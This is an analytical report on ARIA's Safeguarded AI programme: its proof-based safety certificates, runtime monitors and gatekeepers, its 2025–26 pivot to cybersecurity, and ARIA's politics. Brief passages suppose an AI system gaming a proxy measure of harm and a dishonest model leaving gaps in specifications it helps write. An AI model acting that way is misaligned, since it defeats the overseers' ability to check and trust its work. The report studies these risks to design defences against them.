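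Another way to allow for errors is to estimate how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. But this guarantee weakens with each step, and a controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. To keep the extra risk below one in 10,000 for one day, ε would have to be about one in a billion.

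Their boldest reply is that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an AI system carrying out a harmful plan needs to predict only that plan's results, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. People might also be unable to read the AI system's model of the world.

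They are more convincing when they argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing those assumptions down so other people can challenge them. But people may remember the 0.1% figure without the assumptions behind it.

Engineers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, designed a monitor that does this by placing imaginary bets. On the power grid, it might start with £1 and, at each step, bet 10% of its money that the disturbance will rise. Its money would grow by 20% after each rise and shrink by 10% after each fall. If the chance of a rise really is 1/3, the bet is fair and the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, so it raises the alarm if it gets that far.

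If the true chance is 0.4, the money grows slowly. The monitor would need roughly 480 steps, or about 50 disturbances, to reach £100. By then, the chance that a disturbance had already caused a failure would be nearly 40%. The monitor would detect a larger error sooner, and in some systems an early failure might not matter much. An alarm is useful only if there is something safe to do next. A driverless car cannot switch itself off on a motorway, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want every such system to have a trustworthy backup.

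### What counts as harm?

Even if the world model is accurate, the specification may leave out something important. For example, the grid controller might keep every disturbance below level 12 by cutting off power to a hospital. If the specification covers only grid failure, the certificate will still be valid.

The engineers can add a rule about hospitals, and then more rules, but they cannot be sure the list is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this gets harder as an AI system's job becomes more general. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, for example, may depend on many facts about the person receiving it. Developers could measure something easier in place of harm, but a capable AI system might then find ways to score well and still do harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

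Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people if somebody presents it out of context, so an AI system that never produced anything false could still spread misinformation.

One good reply is to specify the behaviour of a whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can define a collision, for example, even though nobody can define exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in every possible image. Another reply is to choose narrow properties that are worth having for their own sake, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right password. Both sensibly avoid a general definition of harm, but they also limit what anyone can guarantee.

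Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. This is only partly true, because a human tester can often recognise a dangerous answer without having defined danger beforehand.

AI might help people write specifications. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that language models can write formal specifications for software, and that automated measures can judge the quality of those specifications at least as well as experts can. The paper still describes the gap between what people intend and what they specify as the bottleneck.

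*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. When AI systems translated instructions into a formal language, they usually got the grammar right but often got the meaning wrong, so a proof based on the translation might give false assurance. The two findings may be compatible, because a programmer can test a software specification on a few examples, which is harder to do with an instruction to treat customers fairly.

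The survey also contains a warning about gatekeepers. In one study of agents that handled transactions, blocking most individual unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, a gatekeeper might let an agent cancel a customer's flight and then block it from booking a new one. Even if the gatekeeper judged both actions correctly, the customer would be stranded.

### Proofs about large neural networks

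The objection about scale has probably weakened the most since 2024. The certificate for the grid involved only thirteen levels. If the grid had 100 parts, each with its own level from 0 to 12, there would be 13^100 possible combinations, a number with 112 digits. No computer could check them one by one, so a proof would have to exploit patterns. The AI controller makes a proof harder still, because a large neural network may contain billions of adjustable numbers, and its developers did not choose them to be easy to reason about.

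Formal verification is difficult even for computer chips. Manufacturers already use it on their designs, but Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural Model Checking* that checking even a small part of a circuit can take days, and that the software sometimes never finishes. They trained neural networks to propose certificates and used conventional software to check them. On 194 standard problems, with a time limit of up to five hours, their method solved on average 11% more than the leading commercial tool and 60% more than one academic tool.

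This is good evidence for Dalrymple's idea that an untrusted AI system can search for a proof and a trusted program can check it. Because the proofs were about circuits, they aren't evidence that anyone can prove much about a large neural network.

One way to avoid the problem is to leave the network out of the proof. A gatekeeper only has to check whether each action is safe, so the proof doesn't need to explain why the network chose it. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that act through a protected interface. The method uses past records to calculate an upper limit on the chance that any AI system behind the interface will reach an unsafe state within a given number of steps. A company could therefore replace its AI model without repeating the calculation.

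This elegantly answers the objection about scale, but it relies more heavily on the other parts of the design. The limit holds only with a stated level of confidence, and only if the records are a good guide to how the environment will behave. Someone also has to specify which states are unsafe.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark says he would rather replace the neural network with ordinary code that can be proved correct. He describes how software extracted the method a network had learned for adding numbers and turned it into code, which researchers then proved correct for any numbers. He admits that this is a toy example. Language models do far more than addition, and much of what they do may not reduce to code that anyone could verify.

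AI systems could also do more of the proving. Dickson accepted that they would help with this but expected them to be of little use for modelling and specification until they were superintelligent, which would be too late. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make formal verification practical on a large scale, because the main obstacle used to be the expert labour it required. But *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) still describes verification as rare in production systems, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no method for AI agents that was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing what people meant and leaving the agent useful.

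### Proofs about real machines

A certificate is also of little use unless it describes the system people are using. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that their machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden defect or backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet could not check at all. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continuous, intrusive inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

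This is a problem for Dalrymple's hope that rivals could check one another's certificates without much trust. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already defeated some formally verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware. They propose starting with simple hardware that provably reveals any tampering, and building more complicated systems out of it. Rebuilding everything from the bottom up would cost far more than £59m.

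Most of these problems are smaller for ordinary software. A program's environment consists largely of the data other programs may send it, which is much easier to describe than a human body, and programmers can often say exactly what the program should do. Dickson thinks verified code will be valuable in places like power plants and water treatment works. ARIA later moved Safeguarded AI in this direction. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he warns that it is no substitute for work on AI safety, and that a plan to build such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

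## Why has Safeguarded AI changed course, and what has it produced?

Safeguarded AI changed course mainly because commercial AI models were becoming capable of much of the work ARIA had planned to fund. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained new AI systems, and in 2026 it shifted the programme's applications towards cybersecurity. The programme has so far produced a good deal of theory, some mathematical models and a better idea of what industry might want. When ARIA described the programme in October 2026, it did not mention any AI system doing real work under a mathematical guarantee.

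### The organisation ARIA decided not to fund

On 2 April 2025 ARIA invited bids to create a non-profit organisation for the programme's machine-learning research. Up to five small teams would share £1m and spend three and a half months writing detailed plans, and one organisation would then receive £18m. ARIA opened the second stage on 25 June, for work that would run from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

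ARIA expected the organisation's AI to be dangerous in the wrong hands, so bidders had to explain how they would prevent theft and how they would decide what to publish, sell or release. It also asked them to measure what off-the-shelf AI could already do, and to forecast how far general progress in AI would improve their results. ARIA had warned that it might fund nobody, and within months the answers to these questions had persuaded it not to go ahead.

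Dalrymple explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the organisation was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not choose a winner. It had not occurred to him that he could abandon the competition so close to the deadline for bids, but the technology officer asked why they did not just stop. Dalrymple agreed that they should, and so did Ilan Gur, the chief executive, when they called him.

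ARIA hires programme directors to make this kind of decision. It had committed at most £1m to the planning stage, and it kept £18m that it might otherwise have spent on something nearly obsolete. But some bidders had spent months designing an organisation that was never created.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA moved the £18m into the programme's software tools, then reconsidered the applications. Nine teams had been working on these since 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had planned to choose two to four areas in July 2026 and pay for working products in them, but it dropped this second round in early 2026. The nine teams could finish their first projects, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress.

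Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as programme director. ARIA said that Dalrymple made the decision and that Ammann had effectively been running the programme alongside him. She had worked on it since before it began, so this was a fairly easy test of whether an ARIA programme can survive a change of director. Someone new to it might have changed much more or taken much longer to start.

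Ammann published the second thesis in May 2026. It reduced the three technical areas to two and renumbered them, so "TA2" no longer means what it did in 2025.

| Area in the first thesis | What ARIA did | Area in the second thesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TA1, Scaffolding | Kept it and added £18m | TA1, Tooling |
| TA2, Machine learning | Cancelled it | None |
| TA3, Applications | Dropped the second round and turned to cybersecurity | TA2, Applications |

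On 20 May Ammann opened a £20m call for cybersecurity projects. If that money comes from the programme's £59m budget, as it appears to, the changes of course have affected £38m, or almost two-thirds of the total.

The call was for three to six "Blue Teams", which would build secure software for about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one "Red Team", which would attack it for £2m to £3m. By October ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. At the prices in the call, eight projects would cost at least £19.5m.

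ARIA still wanted more Blue Teams, so on 4 September it reopened the call to them on a rolling basis, with a first deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. It expected to fund "a small number" of these bids and reserved the right to fund none. Unless the first awards were smaller than planned, any new ones will take the total above the £20m ARIA announced.

### Did AI really overtake the plan?

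In the second thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the changes. One is that AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected. She and Dalrymple both cite METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 60 minutes. For GPT-5, released that August, the figure was 214 minutes. METR later cut its estimates for recent models by up to a fifth, but progress over those six months was still very fast.

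METR's tasks mostly involve software, though, while the cancelled organisation would have modelled physical systems and searched for proofs about them. Ammann cites more direct evidence in the cybersecurity call. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for writing verified programs. Dafny finds many steps of a proof automatically, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers supplied the specifications, so the test did not measure whether the models could write good ones.

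By the autumn of 2025, people could get useful proofs about small programs without training a special AI system. ARIA could reasonably doubt that a new non-profit with £18m would stay ahead of companies with far larger budgets. But ARIA had also wanted the organisation for its security and its rules on who could use its AI. A commercial model can replace the organisation's technical work but not those safeguards, so the speed of AI progress justifies only part of the cancellation.

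Ammann's other reason is that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple had hoped that governments and companies would eventually use the most powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. If anyone can use similar AI without one, a gatekeeper protects few people beyond those who install it. Ammann therefore wants to make society more resilient by making likely targets harder to attack.

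ARIA put the point more strongly when it dropped the second round of applications, saying that progress in AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". "Dual-use" AI can do both useful and harmful things. "Falsified" seems too strong, because a company can still keep its most dangerous model private and governments may still reach an agreement later. Ammann's "less likely" is easier to defend, but it is a judgement about diplomacy, which outsiders cannot check as they can a claim about benchmarks.

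### Other possible explanations

Dalrymple's account of the decision mentions only people who worked for ARIA, but ministers might still have pushed ARIA into it. Formal pressure might have left a written direction, a new condition on ARIA's grant or a cut to the programme's budget, though the programme has kept its £59m. Informal pressure might appear only in letters or board minutes. ARIA published the new thesis before the government changed in July 2026, so the new ministers cannot have caused the change in course.

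Nothing in ARIA's account suggests that the previous ministers pressed ARIA privately to change the programme, but they could have. ARIA would be unlikely to mention such pressure in an interview on its own website, and the public cannot use freedom of information law to ask about it.

A drift towards aims that governments already favour is harder to rule out. It could happen without anyone giving an order, because people who need a government grant every year may come to find the government's interests more convincing. It would leave very little evidence other than a programme that looked more like government policy than it used to.

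Safeguarded AI now looks more like government policy. Ministers showed their preference for security in February 2025, when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), fifteen months before ARIA's cybersecurity call. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government announced plans to use more AI in its cyber defences. The plans built on two pilots that had already helped find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems, and the AI minister argued for a "whole-society approach to resilience". Later that month the government announced £130m for new cyber defence projects and an extra £120m for AISI, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. These announcements came too late to have caused ARIA's change of course, but they suggest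 that the new version of the programme will be easier to explain to ministers than the old one.

The main evidence against drift is that ARIA left its tooling teams' contracts alone, including those of mathematicians who work on category theory, an extremely abstract branch of mathematics. An agency that mainly wanted to please ministers would probably have cut those first. ARIA also backs AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making advanced AI act as people intend, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. This shows that ARIA still cares about the safety of AI itself, but supporting a government institute's project is little evidence of independence from government.

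Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, may also have influenced the choice of cybersecurity, and her appointment may well have mattered more than anything a minister did. She became known for a project on verified security software at DARPA. Dalrymple was already citing that project as a precedent in November 2025, by which time ARIA had named her as Gur's successor, and the cybersecurity call came three months after she started. Her appointment does not explain the cancellation, which Gur approved before she arrived.

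Technical adaptation explains very well why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning organisation. It explains less well why the programme moved to cybersecurity, because ARIA could have used commercial AI models to continue the work on power grids. Dalrymple said in the ARIA interview that information technology gives quicker feedback, and that AI may change society too soon for slower projects to help. These reasons are plausible, and it is also much easier to prove things about software than about the physical world. But ministers' interests and Fisher's experience also favoured cybersecurity, so we cannot tell from the record how much each reason mattered.

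### The helicopter that resisted hackers

Fisher's project, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), began from the worry that hackers could take over military vehicles through their software. The researchers verified the most important parts of a vehicle's software and used them to contain the rest, rather than trying to prove everything about the software.

One of these parts was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. If the core works correctly, a hacker who takes over the camera program cannot use it to reach the program that flies the aircraft. In the best-known test, DARPA gave a team of professional hackers access to one part of a helicopter's computer system, and they could not get from there to the flight controls.

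This is an excellent precedent for verified software under attack, but verification has taken a lot of work. Ammann notes that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. That is about 340 lines per person per year, and many everyday programs have millions of lines. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

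Ammann argues that attackers have an advantage today mainly because of how people build software. A defender normally has to find every mistake, while an attacker needs only a few. If a proof rules out a whole class of mistakes, there are none of that kind for an attacker to find. AI makes this more urgent because it is getting good at finding mistakes. Her examples include Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 weaknesses in the Firefox web browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

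The argument covers only attacks on the behaviour of code. It excludes breaches caused by an employee giving away a password, a badly configured server or a supplier shipping compromised software. Ammann puts the cost of cybercrime at several trillion pounds a year and cites estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of it. She concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least £1tn a year to the world. This is a reasonable estimate of the size of the problem, but ARIA's programme could deliver much of that value only if its methods spread to most of the world's important software.

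### Eight weeks to build and break

The Blue Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, the Red Team attacks it for one week, and everyone spends the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. A team that started on 1 September 2026 could finish eight cycles before the end of November 2027, while one that started in January 2027 could finish five.

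The timetable depends on AI making proofs much faster to produce. ARIA expects a Blue Team to have two to four people, who would verify 80 to 160 lines of code in a six-week cycle if they worked at the speed of the seL4 project. To verify something as large as seL4 in one cycle, they would have to work roughly 60 to 120 times as fast. ARIA expects each team to spend an average of up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over eight cycles, that would be up to £1.6m, or about half of a typical grant.

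The short cycles should show fairly quickly whether the idea works. A team that makes no progress in its first two or three cycles will be hard to ignore, whereas researchers on a three-year grant might not have to show a finished product until the end. But the cycles could discourage teams from attempting anything that takes more than six weeks to prove, such as a large system whose parts depend on one another. ARIA tries to avoid this by letting each target build on the last.

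The Red Team looks for weaknesses that a proof checker would miss because the specification doesn't cover them, such as a route into the system that nobody had considered. It can watch the Blue Teams' work throughout, and ARIA will not appoint the same organisation to both roles. One week is still very little time to attack every team's software, so a failed attack will be only modest evidence of security, while a successful one will be much more informative, especially if ARIA publishes it.

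### The tools and the theory

The first of the tooling area's four parts is theory, where ARIA lists 22 projects at universities including Edinburgh, Oxford, Pisa and Tallinn. Their joint task is to define a mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates, in a single document about the length of a dissertation. ARIA (2024) set aside £3.5m for its first tooling call. If all of that went to these projects, they received an average of about £160,000 each, far less than the cybersecurity teams. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least eleven of the projects were still active in September 2026 and at least seven had closed.

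Engineers already have many modelling languages. They may use differential equations for the flow of electricity, for example, and a diagram of states and transitions for the software that controls it. The theorists want a language in which people can combine such models without rewriting them. It also has to handle uncertainty, both when the probabilities are known and when they are not. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases.

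Combining models is also a way to handle very large systems. Suppose a power grid has two halves, and a minute from now the disturbance in each will be at most 0.5 times its current level plus 0.4 times the other's. One engineer proves that if both halves are at or below 10 now, the first will stay at or below 10 for the next minute. The proof takes one line, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 9. Another engineer proves the same about the second half. Together, the proofs show that if both halves start at or below 10, they will stay there for ever, although neither engineer modelled the whole grid.

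If the second number were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the sum would be 11 and the proof would correctly fail, because the two halves could then push each other past the limit. For a grid with 100 parts, engineers would need 100 proofs of this kind, which is far easier than checking every combination of levels. In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the theory projects, published a paper on a more general form of this reasoning, *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*.

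The second part of the tooling area is infrastructure, chiefly a database for models, programs and proofs. Existing proof software was designed for people, who work slowly and one step at a time. Ammann wants a system that would let thousands of AI agents try different proofs at once, each with its own copy of the data. The database could reject any theorem without a valid proof, so an agent could build on another agent's results without having to trust that agent.

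The third part is about how people and AI agents work together. Once a machine checks the proofs, most of the remaining mistakes will be in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read. ARIA is paying for software that helps them do this, for example by showing them a strange case that a specification allows. If an AI agent writes a rule that a hospital must never lose power for more than an hour, the software might show that the rule permits a 59-minute cut every hour.

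The fourth part draws on law and the social sciences, and ARIA lists six teams working on it. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is studying how to combine different people's views on acceptable risk into one specification. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on ways for the public to deliberate about specifications. A team from Birmingham and the CISPA research centre in Germany is trying to verify an AI system's safety without revealing private information about it. Customers have no way to tell whether a company's certificate belongs to the system they are using. The team's work could help with this, because companies are more likely to allow checks that do not expose their secrets.

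Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the finished toolkit to train their models. A company could reward a model for writing programs with valid proofs. This is harder to cheat at than passing ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He calls the arrangement a "win-win". It might be, but a public safety programme would also be helping companies to build more capable AI. The effect on safety would depend on what else the models learn to do with better reasoning.

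### What the funded teams have found

The applications teams have the most concrete results so far, although these are about possible uses rather than safety. One team, SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, studies the supply of medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. It then built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and used what it learned to pick the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners on products meant to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

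The eighty interviews are a serious attempt to answer one of the original doubts about the programme, that nobody would use a provably safe system. They can show what people in the industry find difficult and say they would like, but not that a company would pay for the product or that a certificate would make deliveries safer. ARIA had planned to test this with working products in a second round, but dropped the round.

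The University of Oxford won funding for two of the nine applications projects. One is about AI systems that run business processes, such as handling an insurance claim. Nobuko Yoshida, Dave Parker and their colleagues planned to describe these processes as probabilistic models and analyse them with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of each outcome.

A small example shows why this is useful. Suppose that each time an AI system reviews a claim, it has an 80% chance of deciding correctly, a 1% chance of deciding wrongly and a 19% chance of asking for more information and starting again. The chance p that a claim eventually ends in a wrong decision satisfies p = 0.01 + 0.19p, so p is about 1.23%. Testing only the first review would give 1%. The difference is small here, but a real process may have hundreds of steps and loops whose combined effect nobody could work out by hand.

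The other Oxford project, SAGEflex, is about the power grid. Britain expects to add millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, and small changes in when they run could remove the need for several large power stations. A central computer would struggle to manage them all, so Thomas Morstyn's team is studying multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error to make local decisions that work well together.

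Grid operators have been reluctant to use this method because it offers no guarantee of safety. If a million cars each began charging at 7 kilowatts because electricity had just become cheap, they would add 7 gigawatts of demand at once, about the output of two large nuclear power stations. The team planned to write safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform for comparing controllers. Operators could then check whether a controller avoids such surges before connecting it to real equipment.

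Both Oxford projects began as plans for methods and tests, so neither was meant to deploy a safeguarded AI system by itself. They were useful preparation for ARIA's second round and are probably less useful without it. Other funders could still build on them if the teams publish their models and test problems.

Some of the best technical results on certificates come from people ARIA funds, but it is not always clear that ARIA paid for the work. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, for example, leads a theory project on supermartingale certificates. He also co-wrote the studies, described earlier, that used neural networks to verify circuits and imaginary bets to detect a faulty model. Ammann lists the circuit study among works that "motivate, ground, or extend" the programme's thinking. A researcher may have several grants for closely related work, so crediting ARIA with a paper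 requires checking its acknowledgements.

### What remains of the original aim

Most of the mathematics of the first thesis remains. Ammann still wants certificates that limit the probability of harm relative to the AI doing nothing, and controllers with a monitor and a safe backup. She still lists power grids, medical devices and transport as possible uses, but they now come after cybersecurity, and she has not decided whether to hold another call for applications in 2027.

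ARIA has largely given up trying to persuade the world to put its most powerful AI behind gatekeepers. A smaller version of the idea may continue in the cybersecurity work on containing AI agents. Software like seL4 could confine an agent to one part of a computer, so that it could not read or change anything elsewhere. This would be valuable, but the agent could still do harm through actions it is allowed to take, such as sending emails.

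The new plan also relies more on commercial AI models behaving well. A proof checker will reject a false proof, but it will not detect a gap that a dishonest model has left in a specification it helped to write. Ammann acknowledges that the benefits depend on how reliable and well aligned AI systems are, and says it is an open question whether the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

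The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and it is unclear who will maintain its tools after that. Under the timetable in the April 2025 call, ARIA expected the engineers to hand the finished code to the new machine-learning organisation for maintenance. ARIA has cancelled that organisation, and Ammann says she is still working out who should maintain the open-source software. Maintenance matters because she expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends.

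Other governments are funding related work. In September 2026 Canada and Germany backed LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio that also aims to make AI safe by design. Bengio wants to build an AI system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own, and to use it to estimate whether another system's next action would cause harm. This is a kind of gatekeeper, but it relies on an estimate, whereas Dalrymple preferred a proof. ARIA had been willing to consider either method for the organisation it cancelled.

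## What happened to ARIA when governments changed?

Changes of government have so far done ARIA very little harm. Boris Johnson's government created it, and Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham have since been responsible for it as prime minister. As far as is publicly known, none of the four has tried to close ARIA, and none has cut its promised funding, cancelled a programme or removed its leaders. This record is less impressive because none of them is known to have wanted to do any of these things.

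| Change | Existence | Money | Research choices | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022: Johnson to Truss | Act passed, agency not yet open | £800m promise stood | None made yet | Chair and chief executive already chosen |
| October 2022: Truss to Sunak | Opened three months later | £800m promise stood | None made yet | Both stayed |
| February 2023: BEIS to DSIT | Legal status unchanged | £800m promise stood | None made yet | Both stayed |
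| July 2024: Sunak to Starmer | Kept | At least £1bn promised a year later | Programmes continued | Both stayed |
| July 2026: Starmer to Burnham, and DSIT to the new business department | Kept | No announced change | Programmes continued | Chair and new chief executive stayed |

The senior minister responsible for ARIA has changed more often than the prime minister. Seven people have held the job since the Act passed in February 2022, not counting maternity cover: Kwasi Kwarteng, Jacob Rees-Mogg, Grant Shapps, Michelle Donelan, Peter Kyle, Liz Kendall and Jonathan Reynolds. They have averaged about eight months each. Four of them have held the job since Safeguarded AI's first thesis appeared in February 2024. This turnover makes it hard for any one minister to reshape ARIA's board by waiting for vacancies.

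### Three prime ministers before it opened

BEIS announced Matt Clifford as ARIA's first chair and Ilan Gur as its first chief executive on 20 July 2022, thirteen days after Johnson said he would resign. A more cautious department might have left the choice to his successor, Truss, whose government lasted seven weeks.

ARIA was also lucky in Truss's choice of chancellor. Kwarteng had been business secretary when the government introduced ARIA's bill, and he was chancellor for all but the first five days of September 2022, the month the Treasury approved ARIA's unusually high salaries. A chancellor with no attachment to the agency might have taken longer to approve them or refused.

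Sunak's government opened ARIA on 26 January 2023 and broke up BEIS twelve days later. ARIA's move to DSIT disrupted little because it had no programmes yet, and its first programme directors did not arrive until October. These early changes are weak evidence that ARIA is protected from political change. They mostly show that an agency with a founding law, a chair and a chief executive can get through a chaotic year if the people around it want it to open.

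### Labour takes over in July 2024

The change from Sunak to Starmer was a better test. In opposition, Labour had wanted ministers to give ARIA a mission and had tried to remove its exemption from freedom of information law. In July 2024 it won a majority large enough to do both in a short Act, but it has done neither.

It was also the least disruptive time to close ARIA, because the agency had barely begun to fund research and few scientists would have lost their funding. Labour was willing to drop Conservative promises. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3bn of computing projects, including £800m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, the same amount the Conservatives had promised ARIA.

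ARIA's statute may explain the different treatment, because ministers needed only a decision to shelve a supercomputer but would have needed an Act to close ARIA. But closing ARIA would also have saved very little at first, because most of its planned spending was still years away. (Labour revived the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2025. A computer can wait a year for its funding more easily than a team of researchers can.)

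ARIA also had allies in the new government. Starmer's first science minister, Patrick Vallance, had been the Government Chief Scientific Adviser when ARIA opened, a post that comes with a seat on its board. While chairing ARIA, Clifford helped Sunak organise the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and later wrote Starmer's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025. His usefulness to both parties probably did more for the agency than any clause in its Act, though advising the prime minister also brought him close to government.

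Labour showed its support for ARIA most clearly in the June 2025 spending review, which offered at least £1bn over four years to "significantly scale up" the agency, according to Times Higher Education. That raised ARIA's average promised funding from £160m a year to at least £250m. Labour was asking departments to justify every arm's-length body at the time, so the increase did not reflect general enthusiasm for such bodies.

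Labour did not slow ARIA's approval of research programmes either. ARIA had approved seven by March 2025 and approved eight more over the following year, and Safeguarded AI continued.

### How ARIA chose its second chief executive

Gur announced in June 2025 that he was leaving. ARIA named Kathleen Fisher as his successor on 19 November (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*), and Gur stayed until she started in February 2026.

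ARIA received 314 applications, including some from company founders and people who had worked at ARPA-style agencies. It said that limited terms for its leaders were part of its design, and promised that its mission and its reliance on programme directors would not change. Fisher had already done a similar job at DARPA, where she ran an office with a $500m portfolio, more than 50 programmes and more than 20 programme managers.

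Fisher's appointment probably followed the Act, which lets the chair choose the chief executive after consulting the other non-executives. ARIA announced her appointment itself, whereas BEIS had announced Gur's in 2022, when the law gave the choice to the minister. But in its announcement, ARIA did not say who had made the decision or whether Clifford had consulted the board. Ministers must have been involved to some extent, because Fisher's salary needed their consent.

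Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) predicted that her appointment would raise questions about a shift towards defence research. A minister who shared that concern could not have blocked her appointment for that reason, because the Act allows a refusal only on grounds of national security.

Fisher had also led DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and an initiative on resilient software. If Clifford and his board did choose her, ARIA picked a leader with a strong record in cybersecurity without being told to. This is slight evidence against the idea that ministers pushed Safeguarded AI toward cybersecurity, but it doesn't rule that out, because ministers appoint most of the people who were involved in the decision.

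The timing of Fisher's appointment helped ARIA. She took over five months before Burnham became prime minister, so his ministers inherited a new chief executive. The Act allows a first term of up to five years, and a full term would take her past the next general election.

### Burnham abolishes the sponsor

Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026. That day he dismissed Kendall, the technology secretary, and put science under Jonathan Reynolds in an enlarged business department, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out where the parts of DSIT would go. It does not mention ARIA, but it says that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) will support everything "from foundational research to starting and scaling-up innovative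 firms", which would naturally include ARIA. ARIA confirms on its website that DBIST is now its sponsor.

ARIA is therefore back in a business department, as it was under BEIS. Verdict sets out the case for this arrangement, which is that a powerful business secretary may win more money for science than a separate science minister could, and can connect research with the companies that might use it. Critics fear that research will become an afterthought.

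Some historical evidence supports the critics. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites Institute for Government research on the large trade and industry department that Edward Heath created in 1970. Later governments broke up departments of this kind, partly because the bigger industries crowded out the smaller ones. The Institute also puts the upfront cost of a new department at £15m or more, and thinks the lost productivity costs much more.

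ARIA could suffer or benefit if ministers are too busy to pay attention to it. A business secretary dealing with steelworks and trade deals has little time to interfere with a mathematics programme, but a minister who has never thought about ARIA might not defend it at the next spending review.

The reorganisation also separated ARIA from most of the government's work on AI. Before July 2026, DSIT sponsored ARIA, led on AI strategy and ran AISI. Now DBIST sponsors ARIA, while AI strategy and AISI have moved to the Cabinet Office. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works in both departments, and DBIST has its own science minister, Chris McDonald. It may now be harder for Safeguarded AI to get the attention of officials who understand it. The reorganisation was an obvious time for ministers to merge the programme into AISI, because they were already deciding where the rest of DSIT should go,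 but there is no sign that they considered it.

Some practical arrangements need updating. Under ARIA's framework agreement with DSIT, disputes go first to the official responsible for sponsoring ARIA, then to the director general for science, innovation and growth, and finally to the department's top official. All three were DSIT posts. DBIST can easily name equivalents, but if it also reopens the rest of the agreement, ARIA will have to negotiate with people who did not make the original promises.

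The change was easier for ARIA's staff than for civil servants. ARIA's staff, who numbered 53 in 2024–25, work for ARIA itself, so they kept the same employer when its sponsor ceased to exist. AISI's staff moved to another department. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur.

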